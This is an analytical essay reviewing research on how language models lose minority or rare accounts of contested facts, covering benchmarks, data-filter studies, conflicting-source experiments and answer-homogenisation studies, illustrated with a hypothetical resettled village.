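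Many models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Turning this on raised complete recall by 14 points for GPT-5.6-Sol and by 13 for GPT-OSS-120B, but by less than 5 for the larger Qwen3.5 models. It slightly lowered the scores of the two smallest Qwen3.5 models, which Pan and colleagues take as a sign that deliberation can suppress the less prominent account. The evidence for that is weak, because the two models lost only about seven and four questions out of 1,094. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, shifted other models' scores by up to five questions.

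In one case, Qwen3.5-4B was asked when Marilyn Monroe died. Without reasoning, it gave 5 August 1962 and added that some accounts suggest 4 August. With reasoning, it gave only 5 August and added that no reputable source reported a conflicting date. The model had evidently learned both dates, so 4 August was lost when it wrote the answer. The benchmark cannot show how common this is, because each model got one question and no follow-up about the missing account.

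Models also differ in which questions they answer fully. When Pan and colleagues took the best answer to each question from all 32 models, complete recall reached 81.2 per cent. On the other 206 questions, no model gave every account. One of these is about the cause of death that Pakistani officials first announced for Benazir Bhutto, the former prime minister. Reports at the time gave both a gunshot wound to the neck and a skull fracture from a fall against her car.

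Complete recall varied greatly with the kind of disagreement. Averaged over all models, it was 38.9 per cent where sources used different measurements or estimates, 30.5 per cent where they defined the matter differently, 18.3 per cent where they differed over timing, and 18.0 per cent where they simply contradicted each other. A dispute about why a village moved is closest to the last kind. Complete recall also varied by subject, at 38.7 per cent for people, organisations and events and 12.0 per cent for government and civic affairs.

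Models seem to recall well-known disagreements more easily. Thirty of the 32 models gave both figures on one question about deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic, where the range of estimates is familiar. None gave both 1974 and 1976 as founding years for Grameen Bank, the Bangladeshi microlender, though 27 gave one of them.

The automated judge is a smaller concern. Three authors marked answers from four leading models and agreed with the judge on 90 to 93 per cent of them. The judge's scores for complete recall were 1.4 points higher than theirs on average. Describing a subject through clues instead of naming it made no significant difference.

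### What counts as an account in ElephantBench

The questions limit what we can learn from these scores about viewpoint loss. Many of those that Pan and colleagues released ask for a date, an age, a price or a number of deaths, and few people hold views about facts such as whether a tablet computer cost $99 or $150. Many also concern people as famous as Shakespeare and O. J. Simpson. Starting from rejected pages does not guarantee obscure facts, because a page can fail a quality filter for how it is written even if its subject appears all over the web.

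Some pairs of answers do not conflict. One question lists both 28 August and 9 September 1828 as Tolstoy's date of birth, but these are the same day in the old Russian calendar and the modern one. Other pairs include a false answer. Three questions about Barack Obama's birthplace list Mombasa or Kenya alongside Honolulu or the United States, so a model that gave only the true answer would get partial recall, even though it had followed the instruction, which asked about reputable sources. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that an account supported on the web may still be an error or misinformation.

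A few questions come closer to real viewpoints. One is whether the death of Rachel Corrie, an American activist killed in Gaza in 2003, was an accident or murder. Another is how many people died in the Wounded Knee Massacre of 1890, with 153 and "more than 300" as the answers. A model can still score full marks on these questions without saying who holds which version, so the test does not measure attribution.

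Some questions also include phrases such as "according to varying accounts", which reveal that more than one answer exists. This hint is in addition to the general instruction to report differences.

The 1,094 questions come from 402 underlying conflicts, so many of them are not independent. At least ten ask for the death toll of the 1918 pandemic, and they accept different pairs of figures. A model that answered "50 to 100 million" would probably get complete recall on the question that lists those two numbers and partial recall on one that lists 20 million and 50 million. "Complete" therefore means that the answer matched one short list, which may omit other published accounts. The two-point difference between Kimi-K3 and Gemini-3.1-Pro is a poor basis for ranking them, because it amounts to 22 questions and could depend on even fewer conflicts. The gap between recalling at least one account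 and recalling both is far too large to dismiss on those grounds.

### How the number of documents affects recall

To see why models recall one account and not another, Pan and colleagues counted the documents in their web collection that supported each side, excluding those used to write the question. They then estimated how recall varied with one side's count while holding the other's fixed. Because a few facts had very many documents, they used logarithms of the counts and reported how much recall changed when a logarithm rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between questions.

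| One standard deviation more documents for | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more common account | −4.0 points | +14.2 points | −10.2 points |
| The less common account | +15.1 points | −15.4 points | +0.3 points |

Models fail less often but give more one-sided answers when more documents contain the common account. When more documents contain the rare account, answers shift from one-sided to complete, and the failure rate hardly changes. If the pattern held for the resettled village, another copy of the ministry's press report would make a model more likely to say that the village moved, and another thesis based on interviews would make it more likely to mention the soldiers.

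These are associations, and the collection is only a stand-in for the undisclosed text on which most of the models trained. Documents that discuss a disagreement might explain part of the pattern. Of the 32 models, 18 gave both of Mother Teresa's birth dates, typically explaining that she was baptised on 27 August and regarded that as her true birthday. A model that has learned this explanation has learned both dates together. Models don't get this help when each source mentions only its own version, which may often be the case in thin records.

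### Whose writing quality filters reject

If the rare account depends on a handful of documents, it matters which ones a filter removes. Many quality filters select text that resembles chosen examples. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit as examples of good text, and random web pages as the contrast. A program learned to tell the two apart by their words and short phrases, then scored other pages by their resemblance to the good examples. Pages with low scores were less likely to enter the training text.

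In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher, on a scale of 100, than pieces about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered a score by about five points, and doubling an article's length raised it by nine. A resident's short first-person account would therefore tend to score below a long official report on the same event.

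With wealth, education and school size held equal, a school in an entirely rural county would also score about seven points below one in an entirely urban county. This difference is modest, and all the social factors together explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools. The filter gave news outlets with good and bad records for accuracy much the same scores, so greater reliability did not make up for the difference.

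Later filters vary in design and effect. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten filters on pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves. One set of rules, first used for DeepMind's Gopher model, checks features such as length, repetition and the share of common English words. It removed 26 per cent of pages from Northern Europe, 30 per cent from Southern Asia and 31 per cent from Eastern Asia. Removal rates varied much more by subject, from 19 per cent for law to 47 per cent for women's fashion, partly because online shops often consist of product lists and pictures. Lucy and colleagues also found that programs meant to keep only English text can reject English pages from countries where English is not the main language, because they assume that a page uses a single language. Such programs could therefore reject a local history in English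 that quotes villagers in their own language.

The clearest evidence of a group losing text comes from *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025). Most of the 16 filters it tested were more likely to keep mainstream white American English than African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans use. One filter, a list of banned words used to build the C4 training collection, removed about 8 per cent of all documents but 37 per cent of those that software had labelled as African American Language. The labels are rough. Native speakers who checked a sample found features of the variety in fewer than half of the texts, and some of the rest were lists of search terms and artists' names.

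Even a filter that treats all writing alike is more likely to erase rare accounts than common ones. Suppose it has a 30 per cent chance of removing each document, about the rate that Lucy and colleagues found for Southern Asia. The flood, which appears in one of the village's ten documents, has a 30 per cent chance of disappearing from the training text. The chance is 2.7 per cent for "by force", which appears in three documents, and less than 0.1 per cent for "by choice", which appears in six. A filter that also marks down first-person or rural writing makes the residents' accounts more likely to disappear.

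These three studies show whose writing filters remove, and the document counts from ElephantBench suggest why that matters. But none of the studies trained one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text to compare their accounts, so they leave untested whether filtering changes what models say. Keeping everything is not an obvious remedy either, because the rejected pages include spam and abuse, and the claim in ElephantBench that Obama was born in Kenya also came from them.

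### What models know about US counties

*LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) comes closer to testing models on the places that encyclopedias cover poorly. It put 14,782 questions about 526 US counties to 13 models. Of these, 6,120 came from the census and similar official data, 4,662 from local newspapers and 4,000 from local discussion groups on Reddit. A typical question from the newspapers or Reddit might be which consulting firm a town hired to review its zoning. Questions from the official data included what share of a county's cropland farmers fertilised in 2022. Numerical answers had to be within 2 per cent of the correct figure.

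On questions without numerical answers, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored highest both with web search, at 56.8 per cent, and from memory alone, at 52.5 per cent. Search did not consistently raise the share of correct answers for the two models tested with and without it.

| Model | Non-numerical, memory only | Non-numerical, with search | Numerical, memory only | Numerical, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
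| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 52.5% | 56.8% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 35.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Search raised Gemini's score by 4.3 points compared with the same model without search. Gao and colleagues attribute a gain of 13.6 points to search, but they compare Gemini with a smaller model, Gemini-2.5-Flash. Search more than doubled GPT-4.1's score on numerical questions but lowered its score on the others by 11.4 points. The scores cannot show whether the searches returned poor pages or the model misused good ones.

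GPT-4.1 answered every numerical question from memory and got about one in sixteen right. GPT-4o, an older model, declined to answer about 60 per cent of them. Declining to answer is more useful to someone asking about a little-known county than giving a confident wrong figure.

Larger models did not do consistently better. Alibaba's Qwen3 models scored between 27 and 28 per cent on non-numerical questions at every size from 14 to 235 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues conclude that the design of current models is unsuited to local knowledge, and that a lack of training data is not the main problem. Their experiment did not vary the training data or the design in a controlled way, so it cannot support that conclusion. A simpler explanation is that many of these facts appear on only one or two web pages, too few for a model of any size to retain. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025,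 so their scores are weak evidence of how newer models would do.

The design leaves out much of what makes a place thinly documented. For the official data, Gao and colleagues needed counties with complete figures on 34 indicators, and only 681 of the more than 3,000 US counties qualified. All the sources were in English, which they acknowledge excludes much Indigenous and immigrant knowledge. The benchmark has 3,793 questions on rural counties, 4,166 on suburban and 6,823 on urban ones, but they report accuracy only for all counties together, so LocalBench does not yet show whether models know less about rural places.

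The benchmark cannot measure viewpoint loss either, because its rules require one factual answer to each question and exclude questions that depend on opinion or have several viewpoints. One rejected example asked what people thought about the schools in Adams County, with the answer that most residents were satisfied. Rejecting it made the benchmark easier to mark, but also meant that the benchmark does not test whether models mention the residents who were not satisfied.

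## Experiments that give the model conflicting sources

A model that answers from memory may omit an account because it never learned it. Experimenters can rule that out by putting the conflicting documents into the prompt. If an account is still missing from the answer, the model had it and left it out. Most of these experiments use invented facts or popular questions covered by many web pages, so they test how models handle disagreement far better than how they handle thin documentation.

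### Answering from search results

Cattan and colleagues collected 458 questions in a dataset called CONFLICTS, of which 115 fell under conflicting opinions or findings. They gave several models each question with its search results and asked for a short answer with citations. Another model judged whether the answer suited the relation between the results. On a contested question, a suitable answer had to report the debate neutrally.

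The plain prompt contained only the question, the results and the request for a cited answer. In a two-step version, the model first labelled the relation between the results, then wrote its answer given that label. For comparison, the model also answered with the label that the human annotators had chosen. These are the percentages of fitting answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on.

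| Relation between the results | Plain prompt | Model identifies the relation first | Model is told the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated or false information | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

The plain prompt did reasonably well except on contested questions, where nearly two answers in three failed. An ordinary fact check would have missed these failures, because the search results supported about 96 per cent of the model's factual sentences. In the sample of failures that Cattan and colleagues read, the answers to contested questions gave either a single viewpoint or several with a strong bias towards one.

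Identifying the relation first doubled the share of fitting answers on contested questions, a gain of about 43 questions out of 115. On the 161 questions where the results agreed, there were about six fewer fitting answers. The usual fault in answers to those questions is expressing needless doubt.

### How far the figures depend on the judge

A later experiment makes the size of this gain uncertain. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 406 of the questions with the same plain prompt. For Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning, the judge used by Cattan and colleagues had passed 65.7 per cent of the answers to this prompt, while the new judge passed 87.9 per cent. On contested questions, the new judge passed 82.4 per cent of answers to the plain prompt and 97.1 per cent when the model was given the relation.

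Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers in both studies, but with different instructions and examples, and Google may have changed the model in between. Even so, the 22-point gap between the two sets of plain answers is more than twice the 9.4-point gain over all questions that Cattan and colleagues got from the two-step prompt with this model.

Both teams had compared their judge with human annotators and found agreement of 89 per cent in the original study and 92 per cent in the repeat. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks because about 90 per cent of the answers in that sample were acceptable, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with the annotators nearly as often.

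Neither judge saw the search results, so each could tell whether an answer described a debate but not whether it left out any of the accounts. An answer about the resettled village that reported the ministry's version and the soldiers but omitted the flood would probably have passed. The percentages therefore measure how often a model acknowledges disagreement, which is easier than covering every account.

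Khatri and colleagues also tested a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on identifying the relation between results. It answered 70.0 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 61.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two models were about equally good at recognising conflicting opinions, so the improvement came from other categories.

Telling the model how the sources were related improved its scores with every judge. Having the model infer the relation itself raised the overall score by 3.7 points with one judge and made no significant difference with another. This is a problem for little-known places, because the person asking is unlikely to know that a dispute exists and so cannot tell the model about it.

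### National histories on Wikipedia

Disputes between national histories are closer to the quarrel over the village, because each side has its own sources and reasons for preferring one version. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) examined Wikipedia articles on the Battle of Posada, fought in 1330 between Hungary and Wallachia, a principality in what is now Romania. The Romanian, Hungarian and English editions together cited 119 sources, only two of which appeared in more than one edition. In the Romanian article, 91 per cent of the citations supported the Romanian version of a heroic defence. The Hungarian article was balanced, with 23 per cent of its citations favouring the Romanian side and 25 per cent the Hungarian. A model classified the citations, and two human annotators largely agreed with its classifications.

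Language explains part of the separation, since Romanian editors naturally read Romanian historians. Creanga and colleagues did not examine an undisputed event for comparison, so an overlap of two in 119 might be normal for a medieval battle. Either way, a chatbot that searches in one language may receive only one side's sources.

Sometimes the supplied text lacks the account altogether. For two decades, Russian-language articles on the Soviet occupation of Bessarabia in 1940 hardly mentioned deportations, and the 2024 versions mentioned them only slightly. A model given the older versions would have had almost nothing to report about deportations, whatever its prompt.

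Creanga and colleagues used another event for their experiment on prompts, the night attack at Târgoviște in 1462, in which Vlad the Impaler's Wallachians fought the army of the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II. They extracted claims from the Romanian and Turkish articles and used a model to pair the claims that conflicted. A pair might contain a Romanian claim of victory and a Turkish claim that the attack was a failed assassination. A model then wrote a summary under one of four instructions, and another model scored the summary from 0 to 1.

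| Instruction | Neutrality | Conflict preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise these sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Preserve the conflict and state which source says what | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the plain instruction, the model tried to settle the dispute and often adopted one side's version, for example on whether the attack succeeded. Explicitly telling the model to preserve the conflict scored best, but asking for a historian's style scored almost as well. Perhaps any hint that the subject needs careful handling is enough to make the model keep the conflicting accounts.

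The experiment covers one event, and a model scored the summaries. The definition of neutrality also favours the winning prompt. Creanga and colleagues call a summary neutral if it represents the conflict accurately and attributes each claim without endorsing it, and the winning prompt told the model to do almost exactly that.

They add that if one source gives 15,000 casualties and another gives 1,500, an answer should report the discrepancy instead of averaging the figures. They also say that models need fact-checking to avoid false balance.

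### Reports on contested subjects

Liu and colleagues found that prompting helped far less. They took 100 contested questions with web pages on both sides and, instead of asking the model each question, requested a three-paragraph report on its subject. "Is infinite scrolling a good web design technique?" would become a request for a report about infinite scrolling. The plain prompt supplied the pages and did not mention disagreement. A balanced prompt told the model to hedge, consider all perspectives and acknowledge potential conflicts. A detailed prompt added rules about attributing information and avoiding definite claims unless the documents agreed.

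They scored the reports with ConflictScore's CS-C, the share of claims with pages both for and against them, so lower is better.

| Model | Plain | Balanced | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

About half of all claims had pages on both sides, whatever the prompt. The most detailed instructions changed the status of about one claim in a hundred for GPT-5.4-Mini and made the score worse for Qwen3-32B.

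### Why prompting seemed to work in some studies only

The scoring partly explains these results. In CONFLICTS and the Wikipedia experiment, a model judged the whole answer, so "Romanian sources call it a victory and Turkish sources a failure" counted as a success. ConflictScore can penalise the same sentence by splitting it into two one-sided claims, and Liu and colleagues suspect this happened with their detailed prompt, which asked for attribution. The flat scores are therefore weak evidence that prompting failed.

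The experiments also gave the models different amounts of help. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model received conflicting claims that had already been found and paired. In CONFLICTS, the model either had to classify the results before answering or was given the correct classification. Liu and colleagues asked their models to acknowledge any conflicts, and the prompt no longer contained the contested question. Reporting a known disagreement is easier than finding one while writing about a broader topic.

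Each of these studies scored its answers by a different method, so their results cannot show how much each cause contributed. People could help settle this by reading the 100 reports and marking whether each one presents both sides.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that pointing out specific conflicts helps models more than a general warning. Four models answered two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with ten search results for each question. General advice to watch for contradictions raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 84.9 to 86.8 per cent. Showing the model which of its claims the documents disputed, and asking it to reconsider, raised accuracy to 89.0 per cent. The other three models also improved more with the second method, but their gains were smaller. Some of the benefit may come from having a second attempt. Each question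 has a single right answer, so the results don't show whether the models would report conflicting views more fully.

In one case the feedback made the answer worse. A model had correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, but it changed its answer to say that chewing gum is illegal, because several documents said so.

### Which source a model follows

Schuster and colleagues studied such choices under tighter control. They made 7,440 pairs of contradictory tables about 373 invented subjects by changing one attribute at a time, such as a birth date or the location of a headquarters. Since the subjects did not exist, no model could have learned the answers in training. Each of 13 open-weight models answered a multiple-choice question about the disputed attribute, once with no sources named and once with a source named for each table.

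They measured preference as the change in an answer's probability when the sources appear. Suppose a model gives an answer a 50 per cent probability without sources, and 65 per cent when the table supporting it is attributed to a government agency and the other table to a private person. The preference for the agency is 15 points. The models saw every pair in both orders, so a habit of choosing the first table would cancel out.

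Eleven of the 13 models ranked government bodies and newspapers above private people and social media users. All of them tended to follow newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Most models preferred a newspaper from the same place as the subject, but only slightly.

A model's stated trust in a source does not reliably predict whether it will favour that source. When Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the answers significantly reversed the models' observed preferences in 38 of 195 comparisons.

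To find out why repetition could overturn this ranking, the researchers ran three versions of a test in which a government agency gave one answer and social media users gave another. The table shows how far each version moved the models towards the social media answer, compared with a single table from one user.

| How the social media answer appeared | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
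| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 points |

The amount of text affected the models' answers much more than the number of people behind it. Naming two witnesses above a single table made little difference, and the models still gave the government's answer. Showing one witness's table twice shifted their answers almost as much as showing separate tables from two witnesses.

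Schuster and colleagues did not test real communities, so applying their findings to one is an inference. In the experiment, rank and repetition favoured different sources, but for the resettled village both would favour the ministry's widely copied report over the interviews in one thesis. Even if thirty residents described soldiers, their number might have little effect because all thirty accounts are in the same document. Publishing their account on several websites would probably help, but it would also help a fabricated story.

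Deleting duplicates before they reach the model is a possible remedy, but Schuster and colleagues point out that duplicates are harder to identify in realistic collections than in their tables, and that a program should consider their source before removing them. If two residents describe an event in similar words, deleting one account as a duplicate would lose the testimony of a separate witness.

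The researchers told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." These instructions weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, worked better on one small model. For the village, though, the original ranking would still put the ministry first.

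### Declining to choose

The invented tables contain nothing to show which one is right, so a cautious model could refuse to pick. Schuster and colleagues repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered". With sources named, nine of the 13 models gave this option an average probability below 13 per cent. Only Qwen2.5 14B gave it more than half, at 56 per cent. Naming the sources made little difference to how often most models declined.

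Declining would not have been ideal either, because it leaves out both accounts. A useful answer would have given both values and said who reported each, but the test did not offer that choice. It therefore shows how readily models commit to one value when they have to select an option, but not how often they would report both in their own words. The models were also fairly old, from 2024 and 2025, and answered without writing out their reasoning.

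*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well models summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two policy questions. Every model was worse at representing the opinions that participants had marked as minority ones. The paper attributes the gap on the tariff question to the scarcity of minority responses. The result suggests that models may not treat opinions equally even when the prompt includes all of them. It does not mean that minority opinions disappeared, and some gap is reasonable if a summary gives space in proportion to support.

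### Keeping rare accounts while rejecting false ones

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions that tests whether a model can report every valid answer in its documents while leaving out errors. A model that repeated everything would include the errors too. Many of the questions concern names shared by more than one person or thing. Asked when Michael Jordan was born, a model should give 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, and ignore an altered page that gives 1998.

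Each question had one to three valid answers, each supported by one to three documents. Wang and colleagues added up to two documents containing a false answer and up to two that were irrelevant or of poor quality. A response passed only if it included every valid answer and no false one.

The experiment compared a plain prompt with a debate. In the debate, separate copies of a model each read one document and proposed an answer from it. Another copy summarised the proposals, and the copies that had read the documents could then revise their answers, for up to three rounds. So even a document that no other document supports gets a full reading. The table shows the percentage of responses that passed.

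| Model | Plain prompt | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.6 | 26.4 |

Two smaller tests with Llama 3.3 70B examine the difficulties separately. One used 200 questions with two valid answers and no false or irrelevant documents. One answer always had a single document, while the other had between one and three. As the imbalance grew, the score with the plain prompt fell by up to 8 per cent, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model suppressing the answer with less support. The debate's score fell less. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to varying scarcity directly, because only the number of documents for one answer changed.

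The other test kept one document for each valid answer and added one to three documents supporting a false answer. The score with the plain prompt fell by 46 per cent. The debate's score also fell but remained higher. The models were therefore much worse at rejecting a repeated false answer than at keeping a valid answer with less support.

RAMDocs does not test the hardest part of the village's case, where valid accounts of the same subject contradict each other. Its valid answers concern different people or things, and contradictions about the same subject come only from false documents. A model could do well by keeping answers about different subjects and, when two answers concern the same subject, keeping only the better-supported one. In the village's case, a model following that rule would keep the ministry's version and omit both the soldiers and the flood.

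Wang and colleagues also argue that when sources conflict, including a false answer can do more harm than omitting a correct one. That is sensible for facts such as birth years, but applying the same rule to a dispute that nobody can settle would encourage viewpoint loss. Attributing each version to its source would avoid both errors, but RAMDocs fails any response that mentions a false answer, even if the response attributes it.

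The models tested in RAMDocs are from 2024, but a newer one has a similar weakness. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests research agents, which search and compare documents over many steps. The researchers left each task and its truthful records unchanged and added one ordinary-looking document that directly stated a wrong answer. The accuracy of an agent running on GPT-5.4 fell by 48 points. The agents did not consistently check the records when a ready-made answer was available. The same problem can arise with a thinly documented village, where a press release says in one sentence that the villagers chose to move and the contrary evidence is scattered through long interviews.

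Khatri and colleagues tested whether models can detect a single false page. They took 96 questions on which the search results agreed and, for each, changed the answer in one result. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52 per cent of the altered sets of results as containing misinformation, and 3 per cent of the unaltered sets. This check is useful for a television premiere, where the one page that disagrees is probably wrong, but in the village's record it could flag the only document that mentions the flood, whether or not that document is right.

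## Comparisons of many answers

Researchers collect many answers on one subject and measure how much they vary to learn whether a model gives everyone who asks the same selection of facts. Most of these comparisons use well-known subjects or creative tasks, so they do not directly test how models handle thinly documented subjects or disagreement.

Answers can be alike for good reason, such as when everyone who asks for a date gets the right one. *Homogenization* means that answers from one or many models become more alike than the human texts or opinions researchers compare them with. Showing it therefore requires a human comparison, which some of the best-known studies lack.

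### Seventy million claims

The largest comparison is by Wright and colleagues, who first posted it in October 2025 as *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* and later revised it. They tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 on 155 topics. Thirty topics were general, such as marriage or nuclear weapons. The other 125 were mostly people and events from 12 countries, such as the Dreyfus affair in France. Each model answered 200 differently worded requests per topic twice, once from memory and once with passages from web pages. The 1.7 million answers contained 70 million claims.

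The researchers then calculated Hill-Shannon diversity, here the effective number of equally common claims about a topic. To compare the AI answers with human writing, they applied the same measure to the top 40 Google results for each topic, although some of those pages may contain AI-written text.

Newer models made more varied claims in every family except Alibaba's Qwen. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored more than five times as high as the version of GPT-4o released a year earlier. But no model matched the web pages returned by search. GPT-5 came closest with an average of 2,621, while the web pages averaged 3,110, about 19 per cent higher. The true gap is probably larger, because the samples captured a smaller share of what search could return than of what the models could write.

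These scores count claims of every kind, so they are a poor measure of the number of viewpoints. If one essay on the Berlin Wall gives its length and another gives its height, the two facts raise the score as much as two rival explanations of why it fell. Answers from newer models evidently contain more varied material, but they may not cover more disputes.

The average model scored about 940 from memory and 1,600 with retrieved web passages. Part of that gain may come from the study's design, because Wright and colleagues shuffled the relevant passages so that the model did not always see the same ones. A chatbot that retrieves the same few pages for everybody would probably gain less.

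Larger models' answers varied less. Compared with medium-sized models, small ones (up to 8 billion parameters) scored 219 points higher and large ones (27 billion or more) scored 186 points lower. OpenAI does not disclose its models' sizes, so GPT-5's high score is not evidence for or against this pattern.

### Differences between countries

When the models answered from memory, topics from most countries had similar scores. Topics from Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil scored higher, but higher scores don't necessarily show better knowledge, because invented claims also raise the score. A model that knows little about the Ethiopian writer Kebede Michael, for example, might invent different details each time it answers. The choice of topics could also explain the difference, since each country had only 10 to 13.

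Retrieval widened the differences, helping most with general topics and with topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China. Wright and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.73) between the variety of the web pages for a country's topics and the gain from retrieval. They ran the searches from the United States, which may have favoured some countries' topics. If the pattern extends to little-known places, retrieval will help least where the search finds only a few pages that are similar to one another.

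For eight countries, the researchers also compared what the models wrote from memory with the English and local-language editions of Wikipedia. They kept only the claims that matched an article and measured how varied those claims were. In five of the eight countries, the claims that matched English Wikipedia were significantly more varied than those that matched the local edition. No country showed a significant difference in the other direction.

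A person who asks in English about an event in one of these five countries is therefore more likely to get facts from the English article than from the local one. Wright and colleagues see a risk that knowledge nobody has presented in English will disappear from answers. Their requests were all in English, though, so the models might draw more on local knowledge when asked in the local language. Article length could also contribute to the difference, because a longer article offers more claims to match.

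The comparison left out Saudi Arabia because the local-language pages had very little content, but viewpoint loss would matter most in cases like this. The whole study has a similar gap, since every topic needed a reasonably good English Wikipedia article. Its results describe famous people and major events, and could be quite different for a village documented by one thesis and a handful of news reports.

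### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, are more pessimistic. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as for a motto or an advertisement, and collected 50 answers to each from every model they tested. They report detailed results for 25 of the models. They used a sentence encoder to score how similar the answers were, with 1 as the maximum.

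Answers from one model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models produced word-for-word the same motto for a social media page on wealth and self-help. When models were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

Such figures need a baseline. Jiang and colleagues report similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2 between randomly paired answers, but those pairs mostly answered different requests, and they note that this is not a matched baseline. Two people describing the same phone case will also use many of the same words.

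Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, sought a fairer comparison by pairing answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. In one test a language model decided which ideas differed, and in another a program sorted the answers into clusters. The table gives the percentage of pairs above each level of similarity.

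| Pairs of answers to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, in one test by Jiang and colleagues | 81 | 61 |
| Different ideas, according to a language model | 54 | 20 |
| Different clusters, according to a program | 61 | 32 |

A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers express the same idea. But the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some excess similarity remains.

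When Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent mentioned a river. The figure was 90.2 per cent in a set of answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. Models favour this comparison, but people have also made it since antiquity, and neither team measured how often people make it today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect metaphors from online workers but abandoned the results because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Without a figure for people, the repetition in the models' answers cannot establish homogenization.

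Most of the variety came from answers that gave several metaphors at once. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 across all 750 answers, but 1.9 among the 617 that gave a single metaphor. Something similar could happen with accounts of the village. If each answer gives only one explanation, nearly all readers may get the same one, even though the model can produce others when it writes a list.

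Changing the prompt helped somewhat. Of two of the strongest prompts, one asked the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and the other asked it to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. With these prompts, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers that a language model could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

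Jiang and colleagues also point to a possible cause in training. They collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers and compared them with scores from reward models, the programs developers use to judge answers during training. The scores matched the human ratings less well when several answers were about equally good or when people disagreed. A reward model that consistently gives the highest score to one of several good answers could train a language model to repeat that answer, although the experiment did not test this.

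### Why the two studies disagree about progress

Jiang and colleagues studied models at roughly one point in time, so their results cannot show whether variety was rising or falling. They also measured the similarity of whole answers, which depends heavily on topic and style. Two essays about the Berlin Wall can sound almost the same but contain different facts.

Wright and colleagues tested how much the choice of measure matters by applying the Hivemind measure to their own set of answers, though with a different sentence encoder. Most of the improvement over time disappeared, except for changes in Gemma 1 and GPT-5, and so did the differences due to retrieval and model size. Since the answers were the same, the choice of measure must explain why their original method found steady progress and the Hivemind measure found little.

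Counting claims is the better method for comparing the facts in answers, because it can separate a statement from its denial. The rise in claims gives little reassurance about variety in style and creative ideas. Web pages were more varied than model answers by both measures, so this finding does not depend on which of the two is used.

### Larger models know more but repeat themselves

Larger models vary less, yet in ElephantBench, the test of conflicting facts by Pan and colleagues, larger Qwen models recalled both accounts more often. Both findings can hold because a model may recall an account when asked for it but rarely mention it otherwise. ElephantBench told models to state every value they could recall, while Wright and colleagues asked for essays and similar texts and counted what the models included.

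Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more of their training text, which narrows what they write when asked about the same topic in different words. They did not test this explanation. Small models also make more mistakes about rare facts, so some of the extra variety in their answers may be invented.

Both results can hold in the village example. Suppose a large model has learned all three explanations for the move, and a small model has learned only "by choice". In twenty essays from the large model, "by choice" appears nineteen times and "by force" once, which gives an effective number of 1.22. In twenty essays from the small model, "by choice" appears fifteen times and the other five essays each contain a different made-up reason, which gives 2.62. The small model looks more than twice as varied, but if somebody asked both models for every explanation, only the large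 one's answer could include the soldiers and the flood.

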